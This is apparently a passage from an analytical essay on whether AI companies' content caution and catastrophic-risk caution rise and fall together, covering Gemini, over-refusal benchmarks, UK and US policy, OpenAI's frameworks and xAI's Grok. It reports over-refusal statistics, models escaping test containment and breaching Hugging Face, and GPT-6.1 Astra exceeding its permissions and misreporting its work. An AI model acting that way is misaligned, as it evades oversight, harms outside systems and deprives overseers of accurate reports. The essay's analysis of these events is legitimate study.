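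He also thought the field was making enemies of people who should be its allies. He considered it "overwhelmingly clear" that neglect of present harms caused more backlash against alignment than inoffensive chatbots did. His evidence was some recent critical press and his conversations with people outside the field, several of whom had felt dismissed. This gives his claim some support, but not enough to justify "overwhelmingly".

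A commenter replied that the people who most needed persuading were the engineers building AI, many of whom saw critics of bias as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". On this view, researchers worried about extinction should keep their distance from those critics. Casper and the commenter could both have been right, since they had different audiences in mind. Dismissing work on bias might offend academics and civil rights groups, while embracing it might offend engineers and, as it turned out, governments.

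In a later discussion, after Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, one participant made a harsher accusation: people worried about extinction had encouraged the confusion themselves because it won them support on the political left. Safety staff at OpenAI had supposedly blurred protecting the brand with preventing extinction because this gave them more influence inside the company. The participant provided no documents to support the accusation. Another participant suggested a more innocent cause, that researchers can't test for a distant catastrophe directly, so they run an experiment on a small present-day problem and describe it as work on the large one. In the same discussion Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many of these arguments took place, said that the staff who do the detailed work on content rules tend not to be those who work on catastrophic risk. He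 acknowledged that teams worried about extinction had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, but said that other people then used it to police content.

If Habryka was right about the staffing, a company could cut one group without touching the other.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Before releasing version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion in November 2022, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data and retrained the whole system. Users had been able to switch off the first version's safety filter, but getting a model to produce a kind of image it was never trained on is much harder.

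Stability AI used a classifier to estimate how likely each image was to be unsafe, and discarded images above a cutoff. A very low cutoff also removes many ordinary pictures of people, because the classifier gives them a small chance of being unsafe. This apparently happened with version 2.0, which users found worse at drawing people. For version 2.1, released within weeks, the company trained the model further with a far more permissive cutoff.

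There were serious reasons for a filter of this kind. A model trained on pictures of children and on pornography can combine them to produce child sexual abuse images, and the developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. Such images are among the worst kinds of harm, though not catastrophic in scale. Public complaints were mostly about lost quality and what users saw as censorship.

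A participant in the discussion of Christiano's warning took the episode as a sign that the backlash had begun, because many users had concluded that they needed to train their own models. This person knew of one machine with four A100 chips bought for this purpose and had heard rumours of a second. One or two machines are a small effect, but the skills can spread further. People who learn to retrain an image generator because they dislike its filter can use the same skills to remove safeguards from other open models, including safeguards against weapons.

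That would be a different kind of spillover from the one Christiano described. A badly calibrated filter would have given more people a motive to learn how to do without one, even if their views on extinction hadn't changed or they had none.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's embarrassment in February 2024 was much more public. Early that month, Google added image generation to Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard. Users soon found that it drew Nazi soldiers, popes and Vikings as people of various races. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google disabled all image generation of people in Gemini.

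Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not show only one ethnicity. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting, and the feature produced false pictures. Separately, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and over-refused because it treated some bland requests as sensitive.

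Both faults came from attempts to correct real problems. Gemini's feature ran on Imagen 2, the successor to the model whose stereotypes Google's researchers had reported in 2022. Varying the people in a picture is reasonable when the request leaves their appearance open, but Google applied this correction where the request or the historical record had already determined how they should look. Testers could have caught this by asking for a few well-known historical figures. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*).

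Critics, largely on the political right, instead saw the pictures as proof that Google's employees had put their politics into the product. Alphabet's market value fell by about $90 billion, and the technology writer Ben Thompson called for chief executive Sundar Pichai to resign. Pichai told staff that the pictures had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". Brin said that Google did not know why its model leaned left in many cases and had not intended it to. He added that thorough testing of rival chatbots would turn up equally strange results.

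Christiano correctly predicted that people would get angry about chatbots they didn't use. Probably few of the people who shared Google's inaccurate pictures of Nazis needed accurate ones. But they were angry about Google's politics and competence, and Quiroz-Gutierrez did not report anyone concluding that warnings about weapons or loss of control were false.

As far as its published policies show, Google did not become less cautious about catastrophe in the following months either. It published its first Frontier Safety Framework less than three months after turning the feature off. This is only weak evidence against spillover, because DeepMind had presumably begun work on the framework earlier and governments were expecting such documents at the Seoul summit. Still, if the scandal had discredited all caution at Google, that would have been a convenient time to delay the framework.

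### How researchers measure over-refusal

Both scandals concerned images. Complaints about text chatbots are harder to assess from anecdotes, because users who post a silly refusal seldom post the many useful answers that came before it. Researchers therefore write sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count how many a model refuses. A typical request asks how to kill a frozen computer program, which a model may refuse because it reacts to the word "kill". *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on controlling refusals, cites two early sets of this kind, XSTest and OR-Bench, as 2024 publications.

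A low score on such a test is not enough to show good judgement, because a model that never refuses anything will get a perfect one. A useful test also includes requests that the model ought to refuse. Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two results. Applied to refusals, it is

*J = (share of risky requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)*.

A model scores 0 if it refuses every request or none, and 0.79 if it refuses 85% of the risky requests and 6% of the harmless ones.

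*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) used this statistic to compare 19 leading models on biological research. It has 47 groups of three requests, and within each group the task stays the same while the biological risk rises from benign to borderline to "dual-use", meaning useful for both research and harm. Keeping the task the same prevents a model from appearing to judge risk well merely because the risky requests concern a different topic. The benchmark also includes 15 requests that any model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those.

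Given identical requests, models refused anywhere from 0.1% to 94.6% of them. The models that refused most were not the best at distinguishing levels of risk. Grok 4.20 was the best at this (*J* = 0.787) but ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, has marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, which suggests that the change was mainly an increase in refusals of harmless requests. In another comparison, half of the 18 models often hedged on dual-use requests and then helped anyway, which a simple count of refusals misses.

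These results suggest that over-refusal has causes besides the public relations worries usually blamed for it. When a model refuses a biologist's harmless question about proteins, the reason is probably catastrophic-risk caution, because developers restrict biology for fear of weapons. The biologist may be just as irritated as someone who wanted a rude joke, and has more to lose. Grok's result also suggests that permissiveness about offensive content doesn't have to come with indifference to biological risk, although one model on one set of questions is weak evidence. *J* also depends on how the researchers sorted the requests. They presented all 141 as legitimate research questions, so some scientists would regard even a refusal at the dual-use level as a mistake.

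Over-refusal also varies greatly by subject. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that assists patients. On average they refused 11.9% of benign instructions, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, but it refused only 2.0% of harmless requests in Meta's tests for Muse Spark. A single over-refusal rate for a model is therefore not meaningful without a description of what its users were asking for.

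Across all the models in the robot study, those that refused more harmless instructions were not reliably better at rejecting harmful ones. Within some model families, though, the more conservative versions refused more of both. A developer that improves its model's judgement can therefore reduce over-refusal without accepting more danger, but one that only makes its model less cautious will probably lose some protection. Political pressure to make chatbots refuse less could lead to either result.

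### Britain renames its institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and the government promised to look at risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech". The announcement listed the risks it would work on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

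Fortune (2025) reported that Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" and that its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". These statements are somewhat at odds with the 2023 promise, but they may fairly describe how the institute's scientists had spent their time. If so, the announcement mostly removed a responsibility that existed on paper.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that bias still mattered but that other parts of his department were dealing with it. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, which covers ways of checking that systems are safe and responsible. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and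 closed models from any source. He also cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore" these risks.

Kyle's letter is good evidence that Britain separated the two subjects on purpose. It mentions loss of control, which is among the most speculative of the risks and the easiest to mock, and which the press announcement had left out. Kyle had no need to mention it if the government had lost interest in safety generally. However, ministers writing to a parliamentary committee also have reason to present a cut as a transfer.

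Politics may also have influenced the change. Days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance had told governments to stop being so risk-averse about AI, and Fortune noticed a similar tone in Kyle's announcement. Kyle wrote that the new name would match "public expectations" of such an institute. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services. A government that wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington had little to lose by dropping "bias" from its list.

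### The American order and Action Plan

The Trump administration was more hostile. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on government purchases of language models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI", although "existential threat" is usually the language of people who worry about extinction.

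The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. It does not name Gemini, but the details match. It blames training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan had blamed a correction that ignored context. Google's failure had become a reason for federal policy 17 months after the company withdrew the pictures. Another example is a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. This is a fair criticism of the model's reasoning, which apparently ranked an ordinary harm above a catastrophe, but the scenario was hypothetical.

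Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral, without "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. Companies can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing a model's instructions or test results, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public.

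*President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a White House fact sheet, presented the order as protection from "biased AI outputs". The administration still aimed to reduce bias, but it had a different bias in mind. Reputational caution was still useful to a company selling to the government, but the company was now most likely to lose political goodwill over output that looked left-wing. The ideological balance that Meta advertised for Muse Spark in 2026 suited this market.

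The administration published its AI Action Plan on the same day. Under the plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would revise its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Yet the plan also calls for tests of advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks and "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives (CBRNE) weapons". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been the US AI Safety Institute until the previous month, would lead the tests.

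The plan goes further on biology by requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on promises. The plan also calls for research into how AI systems work internally and how people can control them. The main reason it gives is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and national security.

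| Decision | Risks dropped or opposed | Risks kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's renaming, February 2025 | "Bias or freedom of speech" | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; loss of control in Kyle's letter |
| US order, July 2025 | "Ideological dogmas such as DEI" | False or inaccurate answers |
| US Action Plan, July 2025 | "Misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" | Weapons, cyberattacks, dangerous biology, malicious deepfakes, uncontrolled or unpredictable systems |

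### Backlash or deliberate separation?

These governments cut their work on bias but kept their safety work on weapons, and in some respects expanded it. This is evidence against the strong form of Christiano's prediction, that the discredit of content rules would spread to all safety work. Governments that thought companies had gone too far in making AI inoffensive still saw help with a pathogen as a separate problem.

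The weaker form of the claim held up better. Both countries removed the word "safety" from the name of the body that tests advanced models. The word had evidently become a liability, whether because people associated it with censorship, regulation or the previous government. The critic of "safety theater" had recommended using different words for different risks, and officials did much the same by calling one set of risks "security". Official texts mainly show what ministers thought would be popular or useful, so survey experiments are a more direct test of whether the public has stopped believing warnings.

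The governments mostly kept harms that involve a recognisable criminal or foreign enemy, whatever their severity. Britain kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are ordinary harms by scale, and the law firm Paul Hastings noted that the American plan treats malicious deepfakes as a threat to individuals and the courts. Discrimination by a lawful company's model involves no such enemy, and neither does an unintended loss of control. Loss of control appeared near the end of Kyle's letter, and the American plan approached it through research but did not list it among the dangers for which the government would test models. A national security frame could therefore protect work on weapons better than work on loss of control, the catastrophe Christiano had most in mind.

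Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI, on his first day in office in January 2025, fits spillover better. The order dealt with discrimination and other ordinary harms, but it also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The political case against the rules on ordinary harms may have helped to end the reporting requirement too. Casper had hoped that rules written for present harms would later obstruct dangerous systems. The revocation showed the risk in that approach, because opponents of those rules can remove the safeguards against dangerous systems along with them.

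The administration had mixed motives, however. In the Action Plan, it objected to the burden on industry, saying that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It made the same complaint about state laws, and it encouraged companies to publish their models' weights, which makes misuse harder to prevent whatever a model's politics. Because it was determined to win a technological race, the administration might have dropped compulsory reporting even if chatbots had never lectured users. It replaced the reporting with testing "in partnership with" developers, which companies can more easily refuse.

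OpenAI loosened its content rules in the same month that Britain renamed its institute. OpenAI's reasons are harder to infer than Kyle's because a company has to consider its competitors as well as politics.

### What people facing ordinary harms lost

Separation may have protected work on weapons, but it left other people worse off. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Other specialists told the newspaper that the government was turning from safety towards national security.

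Kyle's answer was that other programmes would deal with bias. They could do valuable work, but they don't replace the institute, whose scientists could examine the most advanced models, sometimes before release. A scheme that supports new ways of reducing discrimination does not have that access. If a chatbot used by millions gives worse advice to people with foreign names, an outside researcher may discover this only after it has been happening for months. How much Britain lost depends on how much the institute was doing about bias before 2025, which was not very much if Hogarth was right.

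In the United States, companies could still test for bias or misinformation after the changes to NIST's framework, since the framework is voluntary. But smaller organisations often rely on such guidance because they have no specialists. A hospital buying a system to prioritise patients could follow the revised guidance in good faith and never check whether the system treats some groups worse.

The order on "woke AI" puts companies in a more awkward position. It objects to "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so a developer that finds its hiring model marking down women could cite the order to defend a correction. The same passage also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that developers should keep out of their models. A developer that depends on federal contracts might still test for bias and fix the model, but it has less reason than before to publish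 what it found.

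## OpenAI and xAI after they loosened content limits

On 12 February 2025, five months before the American order on "woke AI", OpenAI loosened its content rules by revising its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Elon Musk's company xAI already had fewer such rules, and had promoted its chatbot Grok since 2023 as willing to answer questions that others refused. The two companies can therefore show what happened to catastrophic-risk caution at developers that gave up much of their reputational caution or never had much.

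In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed itself to "intellectual freedom". It wrote that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. Its models should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without an agenda, but should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy. OpenAI was separating talk that might offend from help that might injure, and it kept limits on the second even for harms that aren't catastrophic, such as a home-made bomb or a breach of privacy.

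OpenAI also said that its models should be useful, should not cause serious harm, and should help to maintain "OpenAI's license to operate", which presumably means the tolerance of governments and the public. Companies seldom admit so plainly that institutional risk shapes their rules. Protecting that licence mostly meant refusing more requests before 2025, but after Donald Trump took office that January it could as easily mean refusing fewer. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reported that some people speculated OpenAI was courting his administration. A spokesperson denied any political motive and cited a long-held belief in open discussion. Users had also complained about refusals for years, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to make the change under any president.

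### The adult mode that never arrived

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described this as the company's third big product reversal in a week, along with the closure of its video app Sora and the collapse of a planned $1 billion investment from Disney.

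Critics feared that a sexual chatbot would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual material, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported. The company also said it was concentrating on other products. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* cited the Financial Times's anonymous sources, who said the risk was too great for a feature that would add little to the business.

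Google had weighed chatbots similarly before ChatGPT. OpenAI's reputational caution had therefore weakened on political argument, where refusals annoyed customers, but remained strong on sexual content, where launching it would have upset investors. Concern for children and lonely users could have led to the same decision, and some of the staff who objected probably had that concern.

### The Preparedness Framework

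Nine weeks after revising the Model Spec, OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, which sets its rules for severe risks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but referred only to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals".

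The 2025 threshold is far higher than the one in California's SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet such laws. It uses figures close to California's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet that threshold but not the one in the 2025 document, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. OpenAI said it set the higher threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards dealt with lesser harms.

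OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework if the risk meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and harm of the required size. The harm must also be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools available in about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that three areas qualified:

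| Area | "High" capability | "Critical" capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal |
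| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which executives can reject. A board committee oversees the executives.

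### Why persuasion left the framework

The 2023 version had also tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society, such as labels that show where a picture came from.

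Fortune (2025) reported that removing persuasion from the framework made compulsory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion needs a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI from measuring it. When he put the argument for removal to OpenAI's own model o3, it called the argument logically coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research topic. A chatbot's opinion carries little weight here. The original threshold supports thezvi's position better, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, if such a model is possible, could plainly help to cause severe harm.

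OpenAI's case is stronger for the kind of persuasion that existing models are capable of. A misleading political message has a small effect on each reader, and opponents can answer it, so it doesn't meet the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. But the same reasoning would also exclude damage that builds up slowly, however large it became.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. This moved a risk that OpenAI had once considered potentially catastrophic to the documents and teams that dealt with content, two months after the company had loosened the Model Spec, its main content document. The Model Spec still prohibited political manipulation, and nothing public shows that OpenAI moved persuasion in order to neglect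 it. The transfer is the clearest case of reputational and catastrophic-risk caution overlapping at OpenAI. OpenAI later reversed part of it because of legal duties in California and Europe. Its 2026 governance framework covers "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI listed along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control when it explained how it would meet those duties.

### The clause about rivals

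OpenAI also reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that critics objected to this clause. It resembles the provisions in Meta's and Google's frameworks that consider rivals' models.

OpenAI attached more conditions than the other two. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has done this, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. It also measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a careless competitor can't make OpenAI's model look less capable than it is. Meta's framework lacks this protection because it uses the word "uniquely".

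But "more protective than the rival" is an easy standard to meet when the rival has no protection. The framework also allows the same result in another way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it may consider the risk that other companies' models already create, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that judgement publicly. OpenAI is not known to have announced a change under the clause.

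### From "High" to "Critical"

The framework began to affect releases within three months. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no firm evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It published a system card on the day of the launch.

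In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably rate High for cybersecurity risk too, and said it would set up an advisory council of experienced defenders (Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025)). In February 2026 it gave that rating to a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. OpenAI put both models on sale, so the High rating changed the conditions of their release but did not prevent it.

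GPT-6 Astra was a harder case. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and gave everyone else a version that refused advanced hacking requests.

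This restriction closely resembles Google's on Gemini 4 Argon four weeks later, and fear of embarrassing output explains it just as poorly.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rules is less clear. In 2025 it had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but in August 2026 it only slowed and paused parts of the work. This may have been legitimate, since the company had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and it described the required safeguards when it announced the designation. It had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way by 18 August, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one before it released Astra, or by the beginning of December. OpenAI therefore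 applied the framework's strictest test while it was revising the rules, and it judged the result itself.

### The Hugging Face breach

By then OpenAI had evidence that its models could cause trouble before release. In July 2026 several of them escaped from a supposedly sealed test of hacking ability and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. They were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain them. OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

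OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure but did not prevent it. In the 2025 framework, it warned that a model that was good at hacking and could act alone for long periods might get around the company's own containment and monitoring.

On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger monitoring, training and containment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both the breach and Astra's abilities. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused part of its training and moved resources towards safety. For models close to release, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

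刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, described online commenters who did not believe the explanation and called the pause fashionable marketing. OpenAI has faced that suspicion since it staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Others wondered whether "safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not check, because OpenAI itself judged whether its repairs were good enough.

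The same article contains evidence against the marketing theory. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion between the first and second quarters, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that the company was growing much more slowly than Anthropic. Delaying its next models hurts a company in that position. The figures don't rule out a weak training run as the reason for the delay, which would have been awkward to admit to the same investors.

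### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Eight days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The report came a little over two months after the Hugging Face breach became known. The September incident involved a different model from Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

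Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission it needed, and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also reported what it had done less accurately than its predecessor, which OpenAI described as more deceptive behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. The model had, however, become less likely to give up on difficult work. Jain told the Journal that it was hard to make a model persist through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

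These faults are some evidence that OpenAI acted out of catastrophic-risk caution. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is harder to control, and its predecessor could already break into well-protected systems. An agent with Astra's hacking skills could do much worse than the ordinary harm of deleting the wrong files. OpenAI also gave up a product it had intended for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, shortly before its annual developer conference. It told a newspaper that the new model was more deceptive than the last, though it could have delayed the release without disclosing this.

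Concern for reputation explains much of the same evidence. A programming agent that ignores limits and gives false reports is a defective product, and business customers would have noticed. After the Hugging Face break-in, a second one by an OpenAI agent would have damaged the company far more. Altman had joined other executives that month in calling for slower development, so he would have looked hypocritical if OpenAI had launched a model that failed its own tests. Being open about the faults could also win goodwill from regulators. Holding the model back was a limited sacrifice, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier and OpenAI still had a flagship to sell.

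The breach makes these motives especially hard to separate, because OpenAI learned from it that its agents were more dangerous than it had assumed, and any further accident would now be more embarrassing. The decision didn't follow automatically from a published rule. The Preparedness Framework sets no numerical limit for staying within scope, and OpenAI has not released figures showing how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The remaining evidence is Jain's account, which is specific and did the company some harm. It is good evidence that safety staff could stop a release at OpenAI in September 2026, whatever the executives' reasons for listening to them.

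### OpenAI since October 2026

OpenAI resumed the paused work on 1 October but cut its most capable models off from the internet during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Before resuming, it had its own agents look for ways out. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. On 23 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

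OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. The foundational one is faithfulness to what people intend rather than what they literally ask for (Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). The main news in the February 2025 version had been that ChatGPT would discuss touchy subjects. OpenAI used the new version to address the fault that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, though it admitted that its current models did not fully reflect the new text.

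The model had apparently not appeared by 18 November, when OpenAI cited it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as an example of holding back until it could meet its standards. OpenAI also said there that models now need one safety review before moving from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. If OpenAI had only been waiting for a bad news story to pass, the delay would probably have ended by then, but a model that was hard to fix would also have taken this long.

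At the end of November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits. The suggested yardstick was based partly on how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures for that.

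### Musk's objection to "woke" AI

Musk opposed content limits because, in his view, reputational caution made catastrophe more likely. He thought a powerful system that had learned to say polite falsehoods could not be trusted about anything else. In December 2022 he wrote that training an AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie, and that this was deadly. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the same year he founded xAI to build an AI that would seek the truth.

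This point has some merit, since a developer wants its model to report honestly, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed. But a model can decline to insult people without lying to them, and removing a rule against offensive claims doesn't make those claims true.

In early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok, its chatbot that answers people's posts on Musk's social network X, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. On 12 July it apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had been live for 16 hours. Those instructions told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and it had copied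 the views of extremists.

Microsoft had withdrawn Tay for similar output in 2016. xAI launched its new flagship model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. Within a week, the US Defense Department had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such posts still insulted and frightened people, but a company could now apparently produce them without losing much government goodwill, so a self-interested company has less reason to prevent them.

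### Grok 4's late documents

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. An adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had published no results. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly, and since both worked for competitors they had an interest in doing so. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT agent came out eight days after Grok 4, had published its evidence with the product.

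xAI dated its card for Grok 4 to 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. It issued its first full risk framework on the same date. Like Google and Meta, xAI had promised such a framework at the Seoul summit. It had published a draft in February 2025 and said that a revision would follow within three months, which it did not.

The framework covers malicious use, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. It sets unusually concrete conditions for release. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests xAI wants it to refuse, and must lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. Outsiders can check a number more easily than an executive's judgement. But a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass, which is a strangely loose limit for a company founded to build a truthful AI. Both numbers also measure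 how a model usually behaves, which is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get it to do.

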